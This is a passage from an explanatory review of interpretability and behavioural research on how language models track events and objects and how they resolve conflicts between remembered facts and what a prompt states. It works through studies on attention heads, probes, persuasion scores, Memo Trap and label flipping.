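Their repetition experiment follows the yacht stories, one of which has a nurse talking to either a sailor or an oar after a boating accident. "Oar" was much more surprising than "sailor" at first, but by the third mention the two words were almost equally surprising. Only the largest models closed the gap as completely as people did. Hanna and colleagues point out that induction heads could cause the drop in surprisal for "oar", since the models had already seen the word.

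The context experiment follows the design of the peanut stories and avoids the problem of repetition, because the words it compares are both new to the story. In one story, a diamond tells a girl that he likes to eat erasers and sing songs. The text then calls the diamond either "foolish" or "valuable". Every model had a lower average surprisal for human descriptions such as "foolish", and the large models preferred them in more than 90% of the stories. Without the story, the preference reversed.

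This result rules out repetition of the critical word, but not association, as the word vectors had shown for the Dutch stories. Hanna and colleagues therefore cut the context down to a single clue. They built 10,000 unfinished sentences such as "The chair spoke and began to" and compared the model's predictions with those for two reference sentences, "The chair began to" and one with a human subject, such as "The woman began to". They measured the gap between two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

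D(A, B) = sum over all words of P_A(word) × log(P_A(word) / P_B(word))

The divergence is the average extra surprisal from using the probabilities in B to predict words drawn from the probabilities in A. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

In every model, adding the verb brought the predictions for the chair closer to those for a person. In the OPT models, and by a small margin in the LLaMA models, they became closer to the predictions for a person than to those for an ordinary chair. The effect varied a good deal between sentences. For a kilt that "commented and started to", the most probable next word was "walk". But for a telephone that "sighed and began to", it was "ring", and a dime that had retired was predicted to be "rare" or "valuable".

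A single verb allows much less word association than a whole story, but still allows some. "Spoke" often occurs near other human actions, so it could make "laugh" more likely whoever spoke. A stricter control would be "The woman spoke and the chair began to", where "spoke" describes the woman instead of the chair. Hanna and colleagues say their results can't establish how the models adapt, because they measured only predictions.

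### Impossible events and unlikely ones

A situation model should also help a language model reject impossible events. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five models, from BERT to MPT, on pairs of sentences with two nouns swapped. As with the swaps used to test BERT, association can't make either sentence more likely.

In one group of sentence pairs, swapping the subject and object makes the event impossible, as when a laptop buys a teacher. The models almost always gave the possible version a higher score. In another group, the swap makes the event only unlikely, as when a boy tutors his nanny. The models still did better than chance on these pairs but were much less consistent. One reason may be that a model can score the laptop sentence lower if it has learned that the subject of "bought" is nearly always a person or an organisation.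 A rule like this doesn't help with the boy and the nanny, because both are people.

The models' preferences carried over well from active to passive sentences, but less well when synonyms replaced the original words. If the scores reflected only the event, neither change should affect them.

The possible sentences in these pairs also described typical events, so the models might have been recognising what is typical rather than what is possible. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated the two by varying the last word of a sentence. These are the endings for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

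| Ending | Is the event possible? | Is it typical? | Is the word related to the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

One study tested 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen, on 154 English and 57 Mandarin sentence pairs. The models could usually distinguish the correct ending, such as "doctor", from an unrelated word, such as "stamp", but they were less accurate when the wrong ending was a related word, such as "medication".

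The hardest comparison is between an unrelated but possible ending and a related but impossible one. For example, an explorer could give a car a parking ticket, though it would be odd, but a brake couldn't. All 35 models scored at or below chance on such pairs, giving the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Smaller models often did better than larger ones.

This is strong evidence that association can outweigh event inference when the two conflict. It is weaker evidence about whether the models have learned that brakes can't write parking tickets, because both sentences are extremely improbable as text and the test compares their probabilities, not whether the events could happen. The researchers chose base models to study prediction rather than answers to questions, so an instruction-tuned model that can reason about a direct question might do much better.

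An older set of stories tests whether models distinguish possible events from impossible ones when word association favors neither. In one story, Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water, depending on the version. Clothes are the natural choice, leaves are unusual but would work, and water wouldn't work. To infer this, a reader has to think about what a sweater can hold and what would support a head. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues report that, in work by Jones and colleagues (2022), BERT and a related model didn't reliably score the leaves version above the water version. GPT-3 did on average, but its scores couldn't fully account for how sensible people found each version.

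Probability may be a poor measure of the difference between unlikely and impossible events. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people can tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, but rate the likelihood of both as practically zero. A model could likewise represent a distinction that barely shows in the probabilities it assigns to words.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) looked for distinctions between probable, improbable and impossible events in models' internal states. The differences between a model's internal states for two classes of sentence define a direction, and researchers can compare a new sentence's position along that direction with human ratings. Positions along the direction from probable to improbable correlated with people's ratings of how likely an event was. The direction from improbable to impossible was harder to interpret because it also correlated with how easily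 people could picture the event, whether the sentence made sense and whether it was grammatical. These correlations don't establish that the model uses either direction to choose its next word.

### Who caused the event

Verbs often suggest who was responsible for an event, which linguists call implicit causality. People tend to complete "John scared Mary because" with a reason about John, and "John thanked Mary because" with a reason about Mary.

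Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2023), in *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, tested the model with 246 verbs and 14 pairs of nouns, such as "man" and "woman". Each sentence had one male and one female participant, so the model's choice of "he" or "she" showed which of them its explanation would be about. For the verbs that most strongly point to the second person mentioned, GPT-2 preferred the expected pronoun 80% of the time. For the verbs that most strongly point to the first person, it preferred the expected pronoun 75% of the time when that person was male but only 49% when she was female. A general bias towards "he" could explain part of this difference.

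GPT-2 did much worse when it had to supply the reason itself. Three people rated whether each of 1,000 completions was reasonable, and only 32% of the completions averaged "somewhat agree" or better. When the subject was male, the model's most common explanation was that he was afraid of her, whatever he had done. In one completion, a mother scared a father because "he was a little too big for her".

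A model can therefore learn which person a verb usually points to without working out why that person acted. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its poor explanations are weak evidence of what current models would write. The difference between choosing a pronoun and explaining the event still matters for newer tests, because a test that offers two candidates can't detect it.

### Keeping track of objects

Kim and Schuster (2023) designed a test in which the text determines the answer exactly, whereas stories about peanuts and parking tickets leave the consequences of an event partly open. The text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes objects being added, removed or moved between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

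*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) uses the same test with up to 12 changes. It reports results by the number of changes to the box in question, because a model can copy the answer from the opening description if that box hasn't changed. Models showed some limited ability to track boxes that had changed, and those with more training on code did better. Programs constantly assign new values to variables, so code may give a model more practice at keeping track of changes than ordinary prose does.

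The boxes test covers only part of event inference. Its text states every change, so a model does not need to know, for example, what happens when glass hits stone. This also means the researcher knows exactly what a correct record would contain at each point and can look for that record in the network.

### Searching the network for a running record

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this search on three open-weight models, mainly CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to extract one piece of information from the numbers at one position in the network. If a probe can predict the peach's location from those numbers, they encode it in an accessible form.

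The researchers reasoned that a model with a running record should know the contents of every box by the end of the text. They therefore trained probes on the residual stream at the last token before the answer. These are the results for CodeLlama-13B, counting only objects that the text mentions:

| What the probe had to read | Best accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which box each object is in | Below 30% | About 12% |
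| Whether an object is in the box that the question asks about | Nearly 90% | About 50% |

Other probes could easily detect whether the text had mentioned an object. So when the model answers, it has information about which objects have appeared and what is in the relevant box, but little about what the other boxes contain. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the information they need once the question makes clear which box matters.

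After reading the question, the model seems to collect the relevant pieces of text at the same time instead of working through the changes one by one. If it worked through them in order, with earlier layers representing earlier contents of the box, probes for those earlier contents should work best in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found no such pattern.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because linear probes can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form or at a position nobody checked. The researchers did probe the other tokens of the question and the full stop before it, but the results were no better. They also found no updated contents in the phrases that describe the changes.

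The finding doesn't apply to every trained transformer. Earlier researchers trained a model on moves in the board game Othello and could read the board position from the model's internal state. Small models trained to follow rearrangements can also combine them layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't need a running record for the boxes text, because the text names each object whenever something happens to it and the model can look back for the name.

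### How a model finds what is in a box

Plain sequence copying would find the wrong object. In "the peach is in Box 1, the clock is in Box 2", each object comes before its box number, so an attention head that copied what followed "Box 1" would lead to the clock rather than the peach.

Tang and colleagues traced a longer route through four groups of attention heads. Where the text assigns an object to a box, early heads connect the box number with the object's position in the list. When the question names the box, other heads attend to the earlier mention of its number and retrieve the object's position. A third group carries the position to the end of the text. Heads in later layers then attend to the object at that position and raise its logit.

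The researchers tested whether the middle of this route carries a position rather than the object's name. They took the internal state from a text with different objects in a different order and inserted it into the original run. The model then chose objects from the original text, at the positions indicated by the inserted state. The model uses a similar route for an object that enters a box later in the text, though partly through different heads.

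### Removing an object

Removal is harder for a system that retrieves names from the text, because the name remains there after the object is gone. Tang and colleagues found that the models handle this by adding what they call a "remove tag" to the object's name in the phrase that describes the removal. Later in the network, the tag lowers the object's score relative to the other objects.

They confirmed this by altering the network. When they erased from the object's token the information that the probes used to recognise a removal, CodeLlama-13B started to list the removed object again. Erasing it from the box number's token did not have this effect, although probes could read the removal more accurately there. The model encoded that the jar had left Box 2 in particular, but its output depended on a less specific signal that the jar was gone.

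The original test can't reveal this shortcut because it never has the same kind of object in two boxes. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations where the shortcut should fail. The last two columns show how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
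| Two boxes contain the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each have a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The object returns | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The pills are the clearest case, because a reader with a situation model keeps track of two pills and removes only one. The hat is less clear, since a reader might assume that "Box 0" was a slip and that someone did take the hat out of Box 3. The larger model's success with the returning peach shows that it takes some account of which event came later, rather than relying on the tag alone.

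Erasing the tag restored the missing pill in 73% of CodeLlama-13B's failures and 74% of Llama-3.1-70B's. These figures come from whichever layer worked best, so they may be somewhat too high, but they are strong evidence that the tag caused most of the errors. Erasing it helped CodeLlama-13B with the returning peach only 24% of the time, probably because that problem also requires putting two events in order.

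These experiments are the most direct evidence so far on whether ordinary language models keep a situation model. For the boxes, they suggest that the model retrieves information on demand. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the best models of 2026, most of which outsiders can't probe in the same way because they aren't open-weight.

Newer models also often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which changes the task. Tang and colleagues found that the more accurate signal, at the box number, weakens as the list of changes gets longer. They suggest that written steps help because each one covers only a short stretch of text. A model that lists the contents of every box after each change keeps a running record in the text, where its attention heads can copy from the latest version.

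## World knowledge against what the text says

To measure a model's world-knowledge prior for a capital city, an experimenter gives it only "The capital of Poland is" and reads its scores for the next word. A model that has learned the fact gives "Warsaw" a high score.

Researchers set a model's prior knowledge against the text by putting a false statement about a fact before a query about the same fact, as in "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". They call this a knowledge conflict. "Warsaw" is the remembered answer and "London" is the stated answer. A false statement about bananas gives a model no reason to change its answer about mangoes, but this statement is about the query's own subject. Following it can be reasonable because the text might come from a novel or the model's knowledge might be out of date.

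### Why "London" is an ambiguous answer

Sequence copying, contextual entrainment and using the statement as information all make "London" more likely, as they did "Munich" in the earlier prompt about Germany. Counting "London" answers therefore can't distinguish a model that copies the statement from one that treats it as true.

Many studies replace the second sentence with a question, which removes the exact match just before the gap. But if the model starts its answer with "The capital of Poland is", the match returns and the model can finish the sentence by copying.

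Negating the statement helps distinguish copying a word from using the statement's meaning, because only copying would still favour "London" after "The capital of Poland is not London". Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested this on Pythia models in *Memory vs. Context?*, recording whether "London" or "Warsaw" was more probable. Adding "not" had little effect on the 160-million-parameter model, but lowered the share of "London" answers by 42 percentage points in the 12-billion-parameter model. The smallest model's answers therefore look like copying, while the largest model's depend partly on what the statement says. However, a model could also pass this test by lowering the score of any word that follows "not".

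A model may also answer "London" because it never learned the right answer. Fouilhé and colleagues checked for this by testing models on six kinds of fact without any false statement in the text. Pythia's accuracy rose from 13% in the 160-million-parameter model to 53% in the 12-billion one. When asked who wrote a book, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters got nothing right, so they had almost no knowledge to weigh against a stated author. On capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters were right at least 85% of the time. A false statement about a capital therefore usually conflicts with something these models know, and much of the early work on mechanisms used capitals.

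### Heads for the remembered and the stated answer

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts. Each prompt falsely named the paired city as the country's capital and then asked what the capital was. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and checked which city appeared in the reply.

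They also counted how often each name occurs in the Pile, the collection of text used to train Pythia. The more often a country occurred, the more often the models gave its real capital. The models were also less likely to adopt the city stated in the text when its name was common, such as "Beijing", than when it was rare, such as "Palikir". As model size increased, the models gave the real capital more often, first for the most common countries and then for less common ones.

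A country that appears often in training gives a model more chances to learn its capital, which explains the first result. The reason for the stated city's effect is less obvious. "Beijing" may be so closely linked to China that it is a poor candidate for the capital of Poland, but the researchers didn't test this.

Next, they looked for the attention heads responsible. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, they subtracted the head's direct contribution to "Warsaw" from its contribution to "London". Some heads consistently favoured the remembered answer and others the stated one. The researchers picked one strong head of each type and multiplied its output by a constant. These are the results of changing the memory head, in layer 15:

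| Change to the memory head | Stated answer | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 43% |
| Multiply its output by −0.7 | 86.2% | 4% |

The negative multiplier reverses the head's effect rather than just removing it. If the head normally adds 2 to the lead of "Warsaw" over "London", multiplying by −0.7 makes it subtract 1.4. The 86.2% therefore measures the effect of reversing the head, which may be much larger than the head's normal contribution. Strengthening the same head raised the rate of the remembered answer to only 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention may not be enough to raise it further because the feed-forward blocks also store facts.

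The memory head's weights mainly promote geographical words. When the researchers applied the same change to CounterFact, a collection of facts and false alternatives on many topics, the model gave fewer remembered answers and fewer answers stated in the text. The head seems to supply geographical knowledge rather than promote true answers in general.

### Where the two answers compete

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) traced the true answer and the one stated in the prompt through the network layer by layer in *Competition of Mechanisms*. They took 10,000 facts from CounterFact that the model could complete correctly and built prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". These prompts repeat the wording exactly, which is the most favorable condition for sequence copying. GPT-2 Small scored the stated answer above the true one in 96% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B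 did so in about 70%.

The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to the residual stream after an earlier layer. This gives the scores the model would produce if it stopped at that layer, though the results can be misleading in the first few layers.

In GPT-2's early layers, the score for "Apple" was highest at the word "iPhone", and the score for "Google" was highest at the word "Google". The model predicts the next word from the last position in the text, so information about both candidates has to move there. After the fifth of the 12 layers, "Google" began to score higher than "Apple" at the last position, and the gap grew in later layers. The attention heads contributed more to this gap than the feed-forward blocks did.

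Two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of all the opposition to the stated answer, "Google". They attended to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than attending to "iPhone" and retrieving "Apple" as we might expect. One of them is the copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues had already described.

Ortu and colleagues then increased these two heads' attention to the false word fivefold. The true answer won 50% of the time, up from 4%. In Pythia-6.9B, a similar change to three heads raised the rate from 30% to 50%. They describe this as strengthening the recall of facts, although the heads worked mainly by lowering the false word's score.

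The true answer also won more often when the two answers were similar in meaning, reaching nearly 45% of the time for the most similar pairs in Pythia-6.9B. Ortu and colleagues say that similar words confuse the model. Association may be part of the reason, since reading "Google" could raise the score of "Apple".

### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied the same problem in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They disabled parts of the network a few layers at a time and measured the change in the probability of the model's original answer. For the false statement "The capital of France is Rome" followed by a question, they describe three stages:

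1. In early layers, feed-forward blocks add information to the names in the text, so the numbers at "France" come to carry facts about France.
2. Attention carries the question to the last position, first the relation ("capital of") and then the country.
3. In later layers, memory heads bring "Paris" to the last position and context heads bring "Rome".

The evidence for the third stage comes from blocking attention from the last position to individual words. When GPT-2 XL was going to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, as expected, but blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made it less probable. The false sentence therefore also helped the model recall the right answer, even though it gave the wrong one.

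In another test, the prompt stated both a country's true capital and a false one. GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. But blocking attention now showed that it was copying "Paris" from the true sentence instead of retrieving it from the country's name. So an answer that matches the model's prior knowledge can still be copied from the prompt.

Jin and colleagues then ablated the heads that opposed the answer they wanted. On average across eight models, ablating context heads raised the share of remembered capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and ablating memory heads raised the share of stated capitals from 50.3% to 88.8%. They chose the number of heads to remove on separate prompts, and did not measure how the ablations affected the models' other abilities.

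The heads that Jin and colleagues found using capitals also worked for other facts. In Llama-2-7B, the share of remembered answers rose from 18.8% to 73.7% for official languages and from 30.9% to 90.5% for continents. This seems to conflict with the result in Pythia-1.4B, where the single memory head failed outside capitals. However, Jin and colleagues tested this transfer only on geographical relations, so the heads could still specialise in geography.

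### Facts or copies

These studies left open whether the heads that favour true answers contain facts or only suppress copying. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) told the two apart by making the copied statement true, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by".

They again strengthened the attention of the "factual" heads to the stated word. A head that opposes copying should lower the score of "Apple", just as it lowered the score of "Google", whereas a head that opposes only false answers should not, because "Apple" is correct here.

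| What the heads do | Effect of strengthening them when the statement is false | Effect when the statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress false answers | More true answers | Little change |
| Suppress copying | More true answers | Fewer true answers |

When the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by ten, both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer less often, under 70% of the time. Pythia usually wrote "the" or "also" instead. This is good evidence that the heads suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true.

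The finding also changes how to interpret the earlier jump from 4% to 50%. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the name in the query contained the answer, as "Apple A5" contains "Apple". When the prompt included a false statement and the heads were strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these cases. When the name didn't contain the answer, it gave the true answer in 23% of cases and neither the true nor the stated answer in 45%. Once the heads had suppressed "Google", the model could often copy "Apple" from the name without recalling who made the product.

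Pythia-6.9B seems to have recalled more answers from memory. Only 29% of its prompts contained the answer in the name. On the rest, strengthening the heads still raised the share of true answers from about 30% to 40%. Suppressing the stated answer can therefore help when the model has learned the true one well enough.

Campregher and colleagues also varied the wording of the false statement and the query separately. Besides the plain form, they used "Consider iPhone. It was developed by ..." and "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by ...". This table shows how often GPT-2 gave the true answer with its heads unchanged.

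| Form of the false statement | Plain query | "Consider" query | "Many people know" query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.1% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| "Consider" | 21.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| "Many people know" | 19.3% | 7.6% | 0.1% |

In each column, the true answer is least common when the statement and the query have the same form. The false claim is the same throughout, so a model that only treated it as true should make errors at about the same rate in every row. The differences suggest that models copy more when the wording matches. We can't tell from them whether the remaining errors came from treating the claim as true, from contextual entrainment, or from weaker matches, such as the words "was developed by".

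A head's role can also depend on the kind of answer. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the answer given in the text when that answer was a place, but favoured the one from the model's memory when the answer was a language. Its average effect over all the prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it. Fouilhé and colleagues describe similar findings by Li and colleagues (2025), who saw memory heads and context heads switch roles after small changes to the conflict.

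### What holds in newer models

Most of this work on heads used models from 2019 to 2023. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings of Ortu and colleagues in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Changing two or three heads may therefore have a much smaller effect in newer models.

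The timing seems more general. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to 31 models, including the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, on questions about capitals. In every family, the answer learned in training and the answer stated in the text separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

Their results also show larger models tending to give the remembered answer more often over all six kinds of fact. This is partly because larger models have memorized more of the facts, so the trend doesn't prove that a large model gives more weight to its memory than a small model that has memorized the same fact.

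The link with frequency was less consistent. It appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models but was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3's developers report training on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so even rarely mentioned countries may have appeared often enough for the larger Qwen3 models to learn their capitals well. Alternatively, the frequency estimate may not match Qwen3's training text, which isn't public.

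Training after the base stage had no consistent effect. On capitals, it raised the share of remembered answers by an average of 41 percentage points in the Ministral-3 Instruct models but lowered it by 10 in Qwen3. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without the conversation format and capped its output at ten tokens. This makes the comparison fair, but it prevents reasoning models from working through the conflict before answering.

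### Measuring how far a context moves an answer

Counting the winning answers gives one figure for a whole model, but some statements have more influence than others and some facts are easier to override. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) propose giving each context a persuasion score and each entity (the person, place or thing in the query) a susceptibility score. Both scores use the full set of probabilities.

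persuasion of context c = sum over answers a of P(a given c) × log(P(a given c) / P(a))

susceptibility of an entity = average persuasion over all contexts

Here P(a) is the probability of answer a averaged over all contexts, weighted by how likely each context is. The persuasion score of a context is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of answers given that context and this average distribution. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

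This example uses an invented country, Veldonia, and the probabilities below are also invented. There are two equally likely contexts, one stating that the capital is London and the other that it is Rome.

| Query about | Answer | After "London" statement | After "Rome" statement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Warsaw | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Poland | London | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Poland | Rome | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
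| Veldonia | London | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Veldonia | Rome | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Veldonia | Another city | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For Poland, the persuasion score of the "London" statement is

0.80 × ln(0.80/0.80) + 0.19 × ln(0.19/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10) = 0 + 0.122 − 0.023 = 0.10 nats

The "Rome" statement has the same score by symmetry, so Poland's susceptibility is also 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.50 for Veldonia, so the statement the model reads affects its answer about Veldonia roughly five times as much as its answer about Poland.

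The scores compare each context with the average of the contexts, not with an empty one, so they don't show a change that all the contexts share. In this example, if the model gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.98 with no context, both statements would have lowered it to 0.80, and the scores would miss the drop. An experimenter who wants the distance from the prior has to measure the answer without context as well.

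Du and colleagues calculated the scores for six Pythia models on 122 kinds of fact. For each kind, they used 50 real entities, 50 invented ones and 600 contexts. With open questions, contexts that mentioned the queried entity were more persuasive than the others for at least 95% of the kinds of fact. Pythia-6.9B's answers were significantly less susceptible to context for real entities than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 kinds. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no such difference, probably because it had learned too little about the real entities.

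Among real entities, susceptibility fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in training, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). It was clearer that well-known entities seldom had high susceptibility, while little-known ones ranged from low to high.

A context's persuasion score is above zero if it changes the model's probabilities for any reason, including repetition, and even if it pushes the answer away from what it states. A positive score therefore doesn't show that the model believed the context. On open questions, contexts whose answer the model adopted scored significantly higher than other contexts for only 59% of the kinds of fact. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, therefore introduced a targeted score, which measures how far a context moves the probabilities towards a chosen answer, although copying and belief can still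 produce the same score.

### Familiar phrases against explicit requests

The prior can also be a particular string of words. In the Memo Trap task, one prompt reads: "Write a quote that ends in the word 'heavy': Absence makes the heart grow". The correct ending is "heavy", but the familiar saying ends in "fonder". Memo Trap was one of 11 winners in a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). The task has 936 prompts, and people who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time.

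Unlike in the example about Poland, contextual entrainment supports the right answer here, because "heavy" appears in the prompt. If a model still writes "fonder", the remembered phrase has outweighed both the request and the repetition. We can't be sure that a model that writes "heavy" followed the request, since the word's appearance in the prompt also raised its score.

In another winning task, Resisting Correction, the model must repeat sentences word for word, including one in which "priors" is misspelled as "prios". Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones corrected it more often. McKenzie and colleagues place both tasks in a group that they explain by a strong prior, meaning that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Another possible explanation for Resisting Correction is that the larger models were better at recognising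 misspellings.

The downward trend doesn't always continue in even larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks fell with model size and then rose again. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the tasks still declined steadily.

There seem to be no published Memo Trap scores for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether they still fail on it. Researchers still use the task. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) pairs the prompt above with a version that doesn't ask for "heavy", which measures how strongly the saying alone influences the model's answer.

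*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It tested nine models on genuine riddles and on versions where the well-known answer no longer applies. To measure memorisation, the researchers gave the models the beginning of each original riddle and compared the continuation with the real text. All nine completed one famous riddle about an echo almost word for word.

Models did better on genuine riddles they had memorised well, and worse on altered versions of them. A one-standard-deviation increase in memorisation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for genuine riddles and by 0.76 for altered ones. From a starting accuracy of 50%, that would mean a rise to about 59% for genuine riddles and a fall to about 43% for altered ones. These are correlations, and well-known riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways, but a difference in difficulty alone seems unlikely to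 help on one version and hurt on the other.

A model may also give the familiar answer to an altered text because it treats the alteration as a mistake and tries to help by correcting it. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) gives models the start of an Italian proverb with four invented endings, so that the right choice is "none of the other answers". The researchers noticed that models often assumed the user had made a mistake and changed their answers to suit, so they added to the prompt that the options contained no typing errors. Memo Trap's request is explicit, which makes a mistake by the user less likely, but a model could still treat "heavy" as one.

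## How changes to the prompt change which influence wins

In Memo Trap, adding one request to the prompt changes the correct ending of "Absence makes the heart grow" from "fonder" to "heavy". Experimenters make one such change at a time to strengthen or weaken a particular influence, then check whether the continuation changes.

### Repeating a pattern more often

Adding copies of a pattern to the prompt strengthens the influence of surface repetition. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) put copies of the sentence "Answer is A" before "Answer is" and measured the probability LLaMA-7B gave to "A". The probability rose from 0.03 to almost 1 as they added copies. They also tested OPT and LLaMA models with 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Every model gave a sentence a much higher probability after ten copies of it, even when the sentence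 was a string of random words.

The researchers tested how much of the pattern has to stay the same by keeping some tokens of a random sentence and replacing the rest with new random tokens in each of 20 copies. Keeping a single token was enough to raise its probability. When they kept two adjacent tokens, the probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within a few copies. When other tokens separated the two, it rose to about 0.2, whatever the size of the gap. Sequence copying explains the adjacent case well, because the second token always follows the first. Contextual entrainment could explain the single-token case, but that token also recurred at regular intervals, and a model could learn that pattern.

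Repetition also affects prompts that contain worked examples. Yan and colleagues gave a model solved multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection and varied how often the right answer was D. They moved the text of the right option to D, so the examples remained correct.

| Solved questions in the prompt | Accuracy when the right answer is D | Accuracy when it is A, B or C |
|---|---|---|
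| None | 52.3% | 63.4% |
| Five, with balanced answers | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| Five, all answered D | 77.2% | 58.1% |

If each letter is the right answer equally often, overall accuracy is 63.2% with balanced examples and 62.8% when the answer to all five examples is D. The overall score would therefore hide a strong bias towards D.

The same effect makes examples useful. When the researchers replaced the questions and options in the examples with random tokens, LLaMA-65B was just as likely to answer with one of the four letters. The repeated option letters and "Answer:" were enough to make it follow the format.

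### Examples with the wrong labels

Worked examples often pair a text with a label, such as a film review with "positive" or "negative". Changing the labels makes the pattern in the prompt conflict with what those words meant in training.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples and replaced the right labels with random ones from the same set of labels. They tested six models, each with two methods of scoring, on up to 26 datasets. Performance usually fell by no more than 5 points. In models that predicted the label directly, using random English words as labels lowered performance by a further 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer.

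Random labels contain no rule, so they don't test whether a model can learn a new one. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes a stronger test, in which the researchers flipped every label and the examples consistently called good reviews "negative". Each label appeared equally often, so contextual entrainment favored neither. Because the researchers scored answers by the labels' ordinary meaning, a model that followed the examples perfectly would have scored 0%.

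When the labels in the prompt's examples were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually followed the examples. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, and small models in other families changed little. Google's PaLM scored as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Flan-PaLM was still better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters. Instruction tuning therefore improved learning from the examples, but increased reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more.

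*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that flipping the labels usually makes performance significantly worse, which is evidence that models use the link between texts and labels.

Later results on small models conflict. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, and none learned to use flipped labels correctly. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with about 1.2 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech. The tasks and measures differ, so we can't conclude that models need a certain size to override the meaning of a label. Neither study covers the leading models of 2026.

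### An irrelevant clause in a sum

An irrelevant sentence in a maths problem can strengthen the influence of repetition and association without changing the correct answer. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem in which Jeanne needs tickets for three fairground rides. The added sentence gives the distance her neighbour travels to the bus station, which introduces a new number and mentions Jeanne again.

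OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which wrote out its steps, solved 95% of 100 fairly easy problems. On 4,000 versions with an added sentence, its accuracy was 72.4%. The content of the sentence made a difference:

| Feature of the added sentence | Accuracy with the feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Its topic is related to the problem | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| It reuses a name from the problem | 68.3% | 76.6% |
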